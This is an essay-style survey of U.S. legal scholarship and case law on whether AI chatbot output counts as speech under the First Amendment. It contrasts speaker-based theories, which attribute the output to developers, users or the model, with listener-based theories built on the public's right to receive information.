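# Speaker-based and listener-based First Amendment theories of AI-generated speech

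## What does the First Amendment protect, and whose interests does it serve?

The First Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech," and the Fourteenth Amendment extends that limit to the states. Speaker-based and listener-based theories are two ways of deciding how the limit applies to machine-generated words. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude produces sentences that no person wrote and that often no person foresaw, so it is unclear whose freedom a law abridges when it restricts those sentences. On a speaker-based theory, the First Amendment applies only if someone who holds speech rights is expressing something through the machine. On a listener-based theory, what matters is the value or harm of the words to the people who receive them. The dispute concerns AI output, meaning the text, image or sound that a model generates,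 and not the model's code or the user's prompt.

The debate over First Amendment protection for machine speech is older than chatbots. In *Machine Speech* (2013), the law professor Tim Wu used search engines, satellite navigation and car alarms as examples. In *Siri-ously?* (2016), Massaro and Norton considered "strong AI", their term for then-hypothetical machines that can actually think. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the question practical, and scholars still disagree about the answer. Some hold that users' rights to receive information and to create their own speech protect AI output, as Evelyn Mary Aswad notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers* (2026), while others would give it no such protection.

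### Government action, coverage and protection

The First Amendment restrains only the government. A company that trains its chatbot to refuse questions about abortion does not violate it, even if customers object, but a state law requiring the same refusal would raise a First Amendment question.

Government action includes court judgments as well as statutes. A dispute between private parties does not by itself trigger the Amendment, but *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* explains that the Amendment applies once the state steps in to resolve the dispute. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official sued the newspaper for libel over an advertisement supporting the civil rights movement, and the Supreme Court treated the state court's award of damages as an exercise of government power. So if a man sues an AI company because its chatbot falsely called him an embezzler, the company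 can raise a First Amendment defence even though no legislature or regulator has acted.

Coverage and protection are separate questions, and treating them as one causes much confusion. A communication is covered if the First Amendment applies to it at all, and protected if it also defeats the law that burdens it. Wu takes this distinction from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who holds that covered acts are entitled to consideration under the Amendment but not guaranteed to win. Price-fixing, for example, is not covered. Competitors fix prices by talking to each other, but courts punish them without treating the conversation as a free speech problem. A loud concert in a park is covered, but the city may still make the band turn the volume down.

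Judges seldom say where First Amendment coverage ends, so Wu has to infer a rule, the "functionality doctrine", under which communication that mainly carries information or performs a task is not covered. Coverage matters for AI output because, according to *Unsettled Law* (2024), the government has wide latitude to regulate that output if it is not speech. If it is the speech of a developer or of the model, regulation must pass one of the tests that courts call levels of scrutiny.

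### How hard a speech law is to defend

Which First Amendment test applies depends mostly on how a law defines what it restricts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) distinguishes three kinds of law. A law that bans AI-generated criticism of the president but allows praise discriminates by viewpoint, and a government can almost never defend it. A law that bans all AI output about the president discriminates by content but not by viewpoint. A law that limits how loudly any machine may broadcast in the street is content-neutral.

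Laws that restrict speech because of its content ordinarily face strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and means substantially related to it. They must also leave the speaker other adequate ways to communicate. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, illustrates the difference with punk rock. A ban on the genre would stop a band from playing it anywhere, while a noise ordinance would still let the band play in the daytime, outside residential areas, or at a lower volume. Salib also cites a count of federal cases in which a non-trivial fraction of laws survived strict scrutiny, which lawyers used to call "fatal in fact".

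Intermediate scrutiny also governs incidental burdens, which arise when a law aimed at something else hampers speech. The textbook case is a rule against sleeping in a public park, enforced against protesters who camp there to dramatise homelessness. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule in 1984. Salib describes a core of protected speech surrounded by a penumbra of activities and tools useful for speaking, such as listening or loudspeakers. Some activities in the penumbra get less than intermediate scrutiny; Salib's example is gathering information where nobody has yet spoken.

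The government may prohibit false or misleading commercial advertisements outright, while restrictions on other advertisements for lawful products face intermediate scrutiny. The reason, according to Norton's *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners* (2018), is that true advertisements are valuable to consumers and false ones are not. The audience's interests therefore explain both why advertising is protected and why it is regulated.

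Finally, the First Amendment leaves some categories of speech unprotected. One is incitement, as when a man tells an angry crowd to burn down a shop at once, intending that they do it, and they probably will. Another is defamation, as when a newspaper prints that a named doctor poisons patients, knowing the story is false. The others include true threats (a letter promising to kill its recipient), fighting words (a face-to-face insult likely to start a brawl), obscenity, child pornography, criminal solicitation (offering to pay for a burglary) and extortion (demanding money to keep a secret). Sunstein's rule is that unprotected speech stays unprotected when it comes from AI. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, thinks the Amendment likely protects AI output in general, but he also leaves defamation law and the other exceptions in place.

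Even when speech falls into an unprotected category, however, the government has limited freedom to regulate it. Most of the categories require proof of someone's state of mind. To punish incitement, the state must show that the speaker directed the words at producing imminent lawless action. A public official who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was, and a private person must generally prove at least negligence. To punish a threat, the state must show that the speaker was at least reckless about its threatening character. The government also may not target particular viewpoints within a category, and the Supreme Court has struck down a law that singled out racist fighting words. Salib considers the mental requirements a serious obstacle to AI regulation, since a model can produce a dangerous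 answer that every human involved tried to prevent, and it is unclear what it would mean for the model itself to intend harm.

### Four reasons for protecting speech

Tests alone do not show why courts should extend them to a new kind of communication, so scholars return to the reasons for having a free speech right. They usually give four, each based on a somewhat different view of what makes speech valuable.

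According to the self-government argument, citizens who choose their rulers need to hear facts and opinions about public affairs. Norton counts this as a benefit to listeners, which it mostly is. But citizens also govern themselves by speaking, and *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* observes that even scholars who defend free speech because it serves democracy tend to fixate on the speaker's interest in joining the debate. A chatbot is not a citizen and has no interest in joining the debate, so only the part of the argument about listeners applies to the output itself.

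The search for truth, often pictured as a marketplace of ideas, is more clearly an interest of the listener. A correct proof or a sound objection helps its reader no matter who wrote it. John Stuart Mill added that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them, which seems to count against arguments made by a machine. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, reply that the law still protects a devil's advocate, or someone who impartially recounts the views of others.

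Autonomy arguments for free speech cover both listeners, who need information to make their own choices, and speakers, who need to express themselves to develop as individuals. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin has defended the speaker's interest. As Brown (2026) summarises her view in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, speech lets a person develop a mental life that marks them out as separate from others. This is the strongest basis for a speaker-based theory, but also the one that least fits present chatbots, since, as Volokh and colleagues put it, AI programs "have no self to express".

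The argument from distrust of government focuses on the state. Officials have reasons to suppress speech that embarrasses them, so the law should not let them choose which ideas circulate, even when the speech has little value. Norton also classes this argument as listener-based, because it protects listeners from the government. That seems a little hasty, since the argument is about how officials would use a power to censor, and they could abuse that power over chatbots as readily as over newspapers. Sunstein calls the view that government may regulate AI speech however it likes an "abhorrent conclusion" largely for this reason. Yet Sunstein also insists that a law violates the First Amendment only if it violates somebody's rights, and distrust of officials does not identify whose rights are violated.

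By Norton's count, most justifications for protecting speech rest on listeners' interests, with the speaker's self-expression as the exception. The everyday account, which Grimmelmann (2019) calls the "elevator pitch" version in *Listeners' Choices*, is that the Amendment protects speakers' choices about what to say. Grimmelmann proposes starting instead from how willing speakers and willing listeners find each other. Lawyers can thus talk in terms of speakers while relying on reasons that mostly concern audiences. This mismatch rarely matters for human speech, because there is nearly always an identifiable speaker.

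### Corporations as speakers

Courts have already dealt with one kind of speaker that has no mind of its own, the corporation. Massachusetts made it a crime for corporations to spend money to influence a referendum unless the question materially affected their business, and under the statute a question solely about taxing individuals never did. A corporation that broke the law risked a $50,000 fine, and its officers risked a year in prison. Two banks and three companies, including Gillette, wanted to campaign against a 1976 ballot proposal for a graduated personal income tax.

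The state's highest court upheld the statute, reasoning that a corporation's speech rights derive from its property rights and so cover only issues that affect its property or business. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 5–4 in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Writing for the majority, Justice Powell asked whether the law "abridges expression that the First Amendment was meant to protect", rather than whether corporations "have" First Amendment rights. He reasoned that debate on a ballot measure plainly is such expression, and that it is as useful to voters from a bank as from a neighbour. He also found that Massachusetts had not shown that corporate money was drowning out other voices in its referendums.

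*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) extended the principle to candidate elections. A nonprofit corporation that opposed Hillary Clinton in the 2008 presidential primary challenged a federal ban on independent political advertising paid for by corporations. The Court overruled an earlier decision that had allowed government to ban political speech because the speaker was a corporation. According to the National Constitution Center's summary of the case, the Court held that the First Amendment protected the speech regardless of the speaker's corporate identity.

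One can read these cases as making the speaker's identity irrelevant. Wu reads *Bellotti* roughly this way, as telling courts to ignore who is speaking and look at the expression when a corporation speaks. If courts always followed this principle, a machine's contribution to a debate would have a good claim to protection. But Wu also shows that courts apply it inconsistently. For example, the Supreme Court let a school principal censor student newspaper articles on teenage pregnancy and divorce that would surely have been protected if adults had written them.

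Salib interprets the cases to mean that corporate rights derive from human ones. *Citizens United* describes a corporation as an association of citizens in corporate form. If a group of pastors may publish a plea for civil rights, they should not lose that right by incorporating a newspaper to print it. The company can therefore raise any claim its people could raise, and no others. In 2020 the Court held that foreign affiliates of an American organisation had no First Amendment rights because they were made up of foreign citizens, who had none.

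The 2020 decision is hard to square with the first reading, since the affiliates' words would have informed an audience just as well as an American's. The wording of *Bellotti* is also compatible with the second, derivative reading. The Court said that speech which would "otherwise" be protected stays protected when it comes from a corporation, and "otherwise" implies that the speech already qualifies for some other reason. A bank's advertisement qualifies because human beings decided what it would say, but whether human beings decide what AI output says is disputed. The derivative reading rules out treating the company as an extra speaker with rights no human has, but it leaves open whether the company's engineers are speaking and what rights its readers may claim for themselves.

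### How an AI output arises, and who might claim it

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts as a network of numerical parameters with no particular ability. Developers train it on a huge amount of text (for GPT-3, an early model, the equivalent of about ninety million novels), and an automatic process of guessing and correcting adjusts the parameters until the model can continue text fluently. People then rate its answers for qualities such as truthfulness and danger, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The developer may add written principles or standing instructions about tone and forbidden topics. When a user types a prompt, the model generates a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different words. In April 2023, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a joke advertisement claiming that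 aspirin prevents cancer, and it wrote one with invented satisfied customers. When he repeated the request a day later, he got a differently worded advertisement. That day, ChatGPT also refused to write one claiming that chocolate brownies prevent cancer.

Neither Sunstein nor anyone at OpenAI, the developer, chose those sentences, though Sunstein and the company both helped produce them. Scholars differ on how much each contributed. Salib compares the rating stage to instilling good values in an unruly child, because it gives general guidance but leaves particular answers unpredictable. Volokh and colleagues put more weight on developers' choices about data and feedback, and note that small groups sometimes craft a model's output meticulously to reflect their own views.

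Four parties could bring a free speech claim over AI-generated speech, or have one brought for them. The developer might say that the output expresses its choices, much as a newspaper expresses its editors' choices. The user might say that the model is an instrument for producing the user's own speech, like a camera or a word processor. A reader, who is often also the user, might claim a right to receive the output, a kind of right the Supreme Court has recognised in other settings. Finally, the model itself might be a speaker. Wu, Sunstein, Salib, and Volokh and colleagues all reject this possibility for present systems, while Massaro and Norton raised it for strong AI.

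The first, second and fourth of these claims are speaker-based and the reader's is listener-based, but the same author may make both kinds of argument. Volokh and colleagues argue from the developer's right to speak, the user's right to speak and the user's right to listen, and consider the last argument the strongest. Salib denies that AI output is any rights-holder's protected speech, but still grants it weaker protection for the sake of people who want to hear it. Massaro and Norton asked whether a machine could count as a speaker and based much of their answer on the interests of its human listeners, which they saw as grounds for both protecting and regulating the machine's speech.

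## When is a program's output some person's speech?

The simplest speaker-based theory is that a program's output is speech whenever it sends its audience a message. The idea comes from *Spence v. Washington* (1974), in which a student protesting the Vietnam War hung an American flag upside down and taped a peace symbol to it. The Supreme Court protected the display because the student meant to convey a particular message and viewers were likely to understand it. Wu objects that this test is too broad, because a car alarm would pass it. The alarm's program monitors shock and motion sensors, calculates when someone may be stealing the car, and sends a message that everyone in the street understands.

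### Wu's four boundaries

Wu looks to court practice for the missing element and finds four boundaries to First Amendment coverage. A person must claim the right, the communication must count as speech, and the law must actually abridge speech. The fourth boundary is the government's motive. If that motive is censorial, meaning that the government aims to suppress content, the Amendment applies even to communication that would not otherwise count.

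Wu illustrates personhood with Blackie the talking cat. Carl and Elaine Miles trained Blackie to say phrases like "I love you" and asked people who enjoyed it for donations. When the city of Augusta demanded that they get a business licence, they sued, arguing in part that it had infringed Blackie's freedom of speech. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to hear that claim because a cat is not a person. It added that even if Blackie had the right, his owners need not assert it, since Blackie "can clearly speak for himself."

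Wu compares a computer to Blackie because people have trained it to produce something like speech and it remains their property. Corporations are not human either, yet courts let them claim speech rights, and Wu's best explanation is that corporate speech reflects intelligent choices. That explanation is less convincing now that chatbots write better than many press offices, because a rule based on the quality of the speech would favour chatbots, whereas a rule that only persons have rights would exclude them.

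Courts mostly decide what counts as speech by category, and the categories change. The Supreme Court held in 1915 that films were merely a business, then in 1952 that they were a significant medium for ideas. A court in 1982 compared video games to pinball, but by 2011 games had characters, dialogue and plots, and the Supreme Court protected them.

The state's motive explains why a protester who burns a flag can at least raise a free speech defense, while a man who burns down a rival's house cannot. The state may be punishing the protester for his opinion rather than for the fire. Copyright law lets judges stop the publication of books, but courts usually do not subject it to full First Amendment review because the Supreme Court regards copyright as promoting speech overall rather than abridging it.

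### Carriers and tools

None of these boundaries clearly excludes the maker of a car alarm, a person who meant to send a warning. Wu's answer is the functionality doctrine, which has one branch for carriers and another for communicative tools.

Carriers handle other people's words without choosing or endorsing them. A telephone company has no free speech claim over its customers' calls, but a newspaper has one over its articles, because its editors select them and the paper identifies itself with them. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2006 about law schools that restricted military recruiters to protest the "don't ask, don't tell" policy. It held that the schools were not speaking when they hosted job interviews.

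Communicative tools carry information that performs a task. The standard example is the aeronautical chart. Courts have treated inaccurate charts as defective products without First Amendment analysis, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has compared a chart to a compass. Wu groups charts with words that perform an act when spoken, such as accepting a contract or telling an attack dog to kill.

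Wu draws from these cases a rule of thumb for software that separates speech products from communication tools. A speech product, such as a video game or a blog post, carries its maker's ideas or content that someone consciously curated. A communication tool helps other people communicate or performs a task for its user. Ernest Hemingway may have typed *The Sun Also Rises* on a Royal typewriter, but the novel is not the Royal company's speech because the company did not decide how the story ends.

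On this test, navigation software is a tool. Wu discusses a woman who said she followed Google Maps' walking directions onto a freeway, where a car hit her. Google argued that its directions were protected speech, and the court avoided the question. Wu would reject the argument because directions help people get from one place to another and are not meant to influence their view of the world.

### Search engines and recommendations

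Search engines are a harder case. Search King, a company that promised to raise its clients' positions in Google's results, sued after Google deliberately demoted those clients. In *Search King v. Google* (2003), a federal district court in Oklahoma ruled for Google, holding that its rankings were opinions about the significance of websites and so had full constitutional protection. Wu replies that almost anything automated is an opinion in this sense. An automatic gearbox has an "opinion" about when to change gear, and a will ranks the dead person's relatives, but neither raises a free speech question.

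Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk made a better argument in a 2012 white paper for Google, comparing the search engine to a newspaper whose editors choose the day's most important stories for the front page. Wu answers that a newspaper endorses its articles and usually commissions them, whereas Google only points to other people's pages and disclaims legal responsibility for them. People who find an article through a search don't treat it as Google's statement on the subject.

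Stuart Benjamin's *Algorithms and Speech* (2013) relies on a version of the message test. Benjamin thinks that if Google's engineers program its search engine to favour pages that many other pages link to, each set of results communicates their judgment that links are a sign of quality. Wu replies that the designers of his coffeemaker also hoped to convey quality and usefulness.

The coffeemaker example seems to me a good answer to Benjamin but not to Volokh and Falk. They need to show only that the ranking is Google's speech, not that the linked pages are, and people at Google do choose how to rank them.

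Wu classifies recommendation programs, which he calls automated concierges, by whose preferences they reflect. A program that suggests books based on a customer's past purchases mostly reflects what she already likes, so it is a tool. Wu contrasts it with an imaginary restaurant guide that reflects its programmer's snobbish love of French cuisine. That guide is probably a speech product, because the programmer is trying to influence the user.

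Wu allows two exceptions. First, if Congress ordered Google to demote websites that criticise Congress, the censorial motive would trigger First Amendment review even though the search engine is a tool. Second, users may object on their own behalf when a law burdens them. If a state made search engines block results it considered treasonous, the people who wrote those pages and the people who wanted to read them could challenge the order, but the search engine owner's annoyance would not be sufficient grounds for a challenge.

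### What counts as functional?

This theory's weak point is the word "functional". Wu borrows it from intellectual property law, where a product feature is functional if it is "essential to the use or purpose of the article". This definition only helps if one already knows the article's purpose, and Wu concedes that it is circular. Judges sometimes just decide by looking. When a publisher claimed trademark rights in the gilded page edges of its books, Judge Richard Posner found the gold functional because "children love gold."

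Wu's working distinction is that a tool serves the user while speech tries to persuade. But plenty of protected writing only serves the user. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit cited the First Amendment in refusing to hold a publisher liable for a reference guide to finding and cooking wild mushrooms. In the same opinion, the court compared charts to compasses. But using the guide to decide whether a mushroom is safe to eat is as practical as navigating. Wu cites the case as an example of how courts protect books, yet his test does not explain why the mushroom guide is less of a tool than the chart.

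### One chatbot, three requests

Wu's approach is also difficult to apply to chatbots, because he mostly sorts whole programs and a single chatbot can do what many separate programs do. Suppose a woman asks one chatbot for the fastest route to the airport, then whether she should double her dose of blood pressure medicine, and then for an essay against a new stadium tax. *Machine Speech* does not discuss chatbots, so the analysis of her requests below is an inference from Wu's principles.

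The route is the easy case because Wu's conclusion about navigation software applies directly to it. It should not matter that the directions are written in friendly sentences.

The medical question depends on whether the chatbot's answer is more like a doctor's advice or a doctor's book. A doctor who gives a patient a grossly mistaken diagnosis may be liable for malpractice, and courts see no free speech problem. If the doctor publishes the same mistake in a book, the First Amendment probably protects it. Justice Byron White explained in 1985 that a professional, unlike an author, exercises judgment for a particular client in light of that client's circumstances. Wu raises this contrast for concierge programs generally. A chatbot that takes account of the woman's age and other medicines before recommending a dose looks like a doctor advising a patient, so its advice probably falls outside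 First Amendment coverage. If she had asked how blood pressure drugs work, the answer would be closer to the book.

The essay is persuasive writing, so it is not a tool in the way directions are. But a speech product needs somebody's ideas or conscious selection. If the woman supplies the argument and the chatbot improves her prose, the essay is hers, much as Hemingway's novel was his. If the developer has trained the model to oppose stadium taxes, the essay resembles the French restaurant guide and may be the developer's speech. If she only names the topic and the developer has no view on it, the essay may contain arguments nobody had in mind, and it fits neither of Wu's categories. Even then, a law banning AI essays against the tax would trigger review because of its censorial motive.

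### Salib's case that no rights-holder is speaking

Salib thinks most AI output is like an essay whose content nobody had in mind. He considers the developer, the user, the model and the company, and concludes that none is a protected speaker of that output.

His argument about developers starts from what they are trying to do. In the video game *Papers, Please*, the player is a border guard in a totalitarian state, and the game conveys its creator's thoughts about the banality of evil. The creator can add some randomness to the game, but too much would obscure the message. Developers of large language models instead want a system that can say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, a subject on which probably nobody at OpenAI has anything to say. If Claude names Paul as its favourite Beatle and everyone at its developer, Anthropic, prefers George,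 the system is still working as intended.

Salib adds that developers could hardly make a model express their own message, because the later stages of training instil only general values, knowledge or style. A model with Buddhist values would still talk about unrelated things like the weather. Likewise, if a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said it and may not share the feeling.

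Salib argues that users prompt a model because they want something other than their own thoughts, so the answer is no more their speech than another person's answer would be. The model has no constitutional rights, and neither do foreigners living abroad, who make up most of the world's human speakers. Salib reads *Citizens United* as deriving a company's speech rights from those of its people, so the company cannot claim output that none of them expressed.

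The argument about developers relies heavily on the claim that they have no specific message, but the law does not always require one. In 1995 the Supreme Court let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a group whose message they did not want to convey. The Court held that protection does not depend on "a narrow, succinctly articulable message". Newspapers also print opinion columns that their editors disagree with.

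Salib can distinguish these cases because nobody at OpenAI reads the answer about rootworms before the user does. A publisher who reads someone else's words and chooses to print them may adopt them as its own, and parade organisers can likewise decide which groups march. The disagreement is therefore about whether general choices made in advance can replace a choice about particular words.

### The case for human authorship

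Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, whose 2019 article Salib criticises, argue that a greater distance between a bot's creator and its output should not reduce First Amendment protection. Their examples include bots that endlessly repeat a political slogan. A person chose those words, so the argument needs more support before it applies to a model whose words nobody chose. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson provide some of that support. They emphasise the choices developers make about data and feedback, and conclude that a model's output will often be the developer's speech.

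TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) treats it as obvious that AI outputs are expressive. They often are expressive to a reader, but a speaker-based theory also needs a person who is expressing something through them. The most detailed attempt to identify such a person is the *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that two civil liberties groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, filed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against a chatbot company over a user's death. The groups took no position on who should win.

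The groups' first example is ELIZA, an early chatbot by Joseph Weizenbaum. His rules made ELIZA ask about other relatives when a user mentioned "my mother," but about the father when a user mentioned "my father." Weizenbaum could not predict every reply, since replies often quoted the user, but the rules were his and reflected his assumptions. The groups argue that modern developers do the same on a larger scale when they label training data or instruct human raters. A developer could, for instance, have raters reward answers critical of abortion. The groups also cite a Supreme Court case about cable companies to show that a speaker does not need perfect control over the final message.

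The groups argue that users also speak through chatbots, as when someone asks for a polite email telling a neighbour to turn down the music. Salib's claim that users want something new seems too sweeping here, because the sender knows what she wants to say and wants help saying it.

The brief is most convincing where a person chose the content. It describes how X Corp.'s chatbot brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, because programmers had instructed it to emphasise the subject. Somebody at the company wanted to send that message. Other examples stretch the idea of expression. The groups count even unconscious bias in labelling images as an expressive choice. They also discuss a journalist who was astonished when his prompts led Microsoft's chatbot to profess secret desires. In their view, the output reflected his wish to create speech with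 that meaning, although he had not noticed giving the instruction. If people can speak without knowing it and be astonished by the result, it is hard to see what would not count as their speech.

### Handing the choice to an algorithm

The Supreme Court has come close to addressing this problem once, in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies moderate posts. The majority regarded moderation under a platform's written standards as expression, but explicitly left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are also expression.

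Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority in full, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) notes, but wrote separately to raise questions for later cases. One was whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful posts, leaving a language model to determine what is hateful. Barrett did not answer, though she suggested that technology may weaken the link between a platform's actions and people's right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

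Barrett's remarks concerned the handling of other people's posts, and a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute criticizes the judge in *Garcia* for applying them to chatbots. But Barrett's question about human choice also arises for chatbots, because "remove what is hateful" and "give helpful answers" are both general instructions that a model turns into particular results.

In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose refused to block a California law that bars platforms from showing minors personalised feeds without a parent's consent (Davila, 2026, *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*). *Moody* had left the First Amendment status of such feeds open. Meta, TikTok and Google argued that their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find this content interesting. Their systems estimate how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to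 the end, and combine these estimates into a ranking score.

Davila found that the companies had not shown this to be expression. The feed was "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. The engineers' decision to aim for engagement did not change that, because the algorithm, not a person, determined what was interesting. Executives don't show someone cat videos because they believe cats are good. A rule against hate speech is different, since people at the company wrote it and it expresses a moral judgment. Davila also rejected a claim based on users' right to receive information, noting that minors could still search for what they wanted.

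This is close to Wu's view that a recommender is a tool to the extent that it tells users about themselves. Critics think the line between moderating and recommending is artificial. Mike Masnick objects in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) that courts have built a rule on a question that Barrett raised but did not explore. Calvert's *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026) calls the decision a blow to the platforms' First Amendment rights. The decision is preliminary, and Davila acknowledged that further facts could change the result. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the companies have appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where California filed its papers in October.

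Davila's ruling did not concern chatbots, but his reasoning would divide their output by whether people at the company had decided what it should say. When a chatbot follows a written rule and refuses to explain how to make a chemical weapon, people at the company have decided what it should not say, much as they do when they ban hate speech. When it describes the corn rootworm, they have decided only that it should be helpful, and the model has generated the rest. The comparison with a mirror fits chatbots less well, though, because a chatbot can tell users things they neither knew nor wanted to hear.

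## Can listeners' interests protect words that no person spoke?

Suppose a state forbids chatbots to discuss a ballot measure, and a voter objects because she wanted a chatbot to explain it. If no person is speaking through the chatbot, her interest in the explanation is the main thing left to weigh against the ban. Lawyers use an interest like hers in three ways. They cite it as the reason the explanation is valuable, as the basis of a right to receive the explanation that she can enforce in court, and as a justification for regulation, such as a penalty for a company whose chatbot gives her the wrong polling date. An argument can succeed in one of these uses and fail in another. For example, library books are valuable to readers, but no reader can make a city buy the book she wants.

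### Do the reasons for free speech require a human speaker?

Massaro and Norton started with the value of speech, checking whether each standard justification for protecting it depends on the speaker being human. One justification is self-government. Higby (2021), in *Navigating the Speech Rights of Autonomous Robots*, recounts the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn's view that democracy does not require that everyone speak, only that "everything worth saying shall be said." A machine can supply some of what is worth saying. Other democratic theorists care more about people taking part in a shared public culture, but people can do that with information from a machine.

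The remaining listener-based arguments, including the argument from distrust of government, also do not depend on who is speaking. A patient choosing between two treatments, for example, needs accurate information whatever its source.

Speaker autonomy is the hardest rationale to apply to AI speech, because it gives no reason to protect a program that gains nothing by speaking. Massaro and Norton did not think this settled the question. Norton recalls that they predicted that, as AI speech became more common and valuable, theorists would have to define more precisely which speakers count. A theorist who chose the capacity for independent thought as the test might have to include strong AI. The constitutional scholar Alexander Tsesis takes the opposite view in Stanford Law School's *The Declaration In the Age of General Purpose AI*, arguing that speech rights belong to beings with consciousness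 and moral agency and that AI systems should not hold them. But the listener-based arguments do not depend on the machine having rights.

Massaro and Norton found "surprisingly few barriers" to First Amendment coverage of strong AI, which is weaker than finding a positive reason for it. They called coverage "possible, but not inevitable." Salib describes them as arguing that existing law does not rule out sufficiently complex AIs already having rights, which makes their claim sound more immediate than it was.

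Much of their reasoning still applies to today's models, because a voter can learn from a good explanation whether or not the machine that produced it can think. Their description of machines' speech as "theirs, not ours" is harder to apply. It assumes a machine independent enough to be a speaker itself, and scholars who attribute AI output to developers or users reject that assumption for present systems.

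### What *Siri-ously 2.0* added

Massaro, Norton and Kaminski, in *Siri-ously 2.0* (2017), defended the earlier conclusion against objections and put more emphasis on its implications for free speech law generally. They said that strong AI might never exist, but that thinking about it exposes a "surprising lack of humanness" at the core of First Amendment doctrine. They argued that if speech rights for robots seem absurd, the cause is the law's existing focus on benefiting listeners and restraining government.

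Ann Bartow, who reviewed a draft for Jotwell, describes how they answered several objections. They responded to the objection that machines have no emotions by pointing out that corporations have speech rights and that the law protects cruel speech regardless of the pain it causes. Defamation law's mental-state requirements pose a harder problem. They suggested that courts could treat an AI as a dependent legal person, and Bartow notes that an AI found liable could be unplugged.

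They also had to explain why their argument would not protect animals. They answered that people build computers to serve human informational needs, whereas animals have no such purpose. This distinction does not quite work, because police train sniffer dogs to tell them where drugs are, and nobody thinks the First Amendment covers the dogs' barking.

The problem is worse for Ronald Collins and David Skover, whose book *Robotica* (2018) defends what they call "intentionless free speech." They write, in a passage quoted by Norton, that what matters is whether "the receiver experiences robotic speech as meaningful and potentially useful or valuable." *Against Theory, now with bots!* traces this idea to reader-response criticism, a 1970s school of literary theory that stressed the reader's experience of a text, and calls intentionless speech a fallacy. Whoever is right about literary theory,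 the test covers too much, because a hiker may find a rock formation meaningful and a thermometer useful.

Norton sums up the law by saying that it may be "listeners all the way down." Kendrick (2017), in *Are Speech Rights for Speakers?*, resists this view and argues that it is logical for speakers to have rights of their own. Even if so, listeners can have rights too, and the Supreme Court has said in a handful of cases that they do.

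### The right to receive

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court considered a federal law that made the Post Office hold "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont sued after the Post Office held his copy of the *Peking Review*. The Court struck the law down because it burdened the addressee's own First Amendment rights. Justice William Brennan wrote in a concurrence that a marketplace of ideas with sellers but no buyers would be barren. He also noted that the case might have been troublesome if the addressees had relied on the foreign senders' rights, but they had asserted their own.

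The listeners lost in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, but a statute barred advocates of communism from entering the country, and the Attorney General refused to waive it for him. Mandel, as a foreigner abroad, had no constitutional right to enter. The Court accepted that the professors had a First Amendment interest in hearing him, but it would not weigh that interest once the government gave a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason for refusing the waiver. The government's reason was that Mandel had broken the conditions of an earlier visa.

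In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), consumers challenged a ban on advertising prescription drug prices. In one part of Virginia, the same amount of the antibiotic tetracycline cost from $1.20 to $9.00. The Court ruled for the consumers and held that the First Amendment protects a communication's recipients as well as its source. But it also wrote that "freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker."

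The Court made this remark while explaining why consumers could sue over advertisements that pharmacists would place if the law let them. It was not considering machines. A chatbot is not willing in any ordinary sense, so the voter's claim depends on who must be willing. The remark may mean only that listeners cannot force information out of someone who would rather keep quiet, in which case a company willing to supply the chatbot might be enough. If the speaker must be a person who wants to say the particular words, the voter loses.

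*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) limits which listeners can sue. Two states and five social media users accused federal officials of pressing platforms to remove posts. One of their arguments was that the removals denied them other people's speech. The Court called this theory "startlingly broad" and required a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker," citing *Mandel* as an example. The voter who asked a chatbot a question has a much closer connection to its answer than a social media user has to every post on a platform. The citation to *Mandel* shows that the "speaker" need not hold First Amendment rights, because Mandel did not.

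So the right to receive can protect speech whose source has no rights. TechFreedom puts this right first among its arguments for protecting AI output. But *Lamont* and *Mandel* both involved people with something to say, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* notes that in later commercial cases the Court also assumed there were human speakers behind the corporations. Extending the right to a chatbot's answer seems reasonable because the recipient's interest is much the same, but these precedents do not require it.

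### Salib's middle position

Salib accepts the extension but thinks the resulting protection is weak. He compares a model to Mandel, since both can offer Americans useful ideas without having constitutional rights. He argues that listeners get strong protection when the speaker is also protected, because a right to speak would mean little if the government could stop everyone from listening. When only the listener has rights, the government needs only a legitimate reason that is not a pretext.

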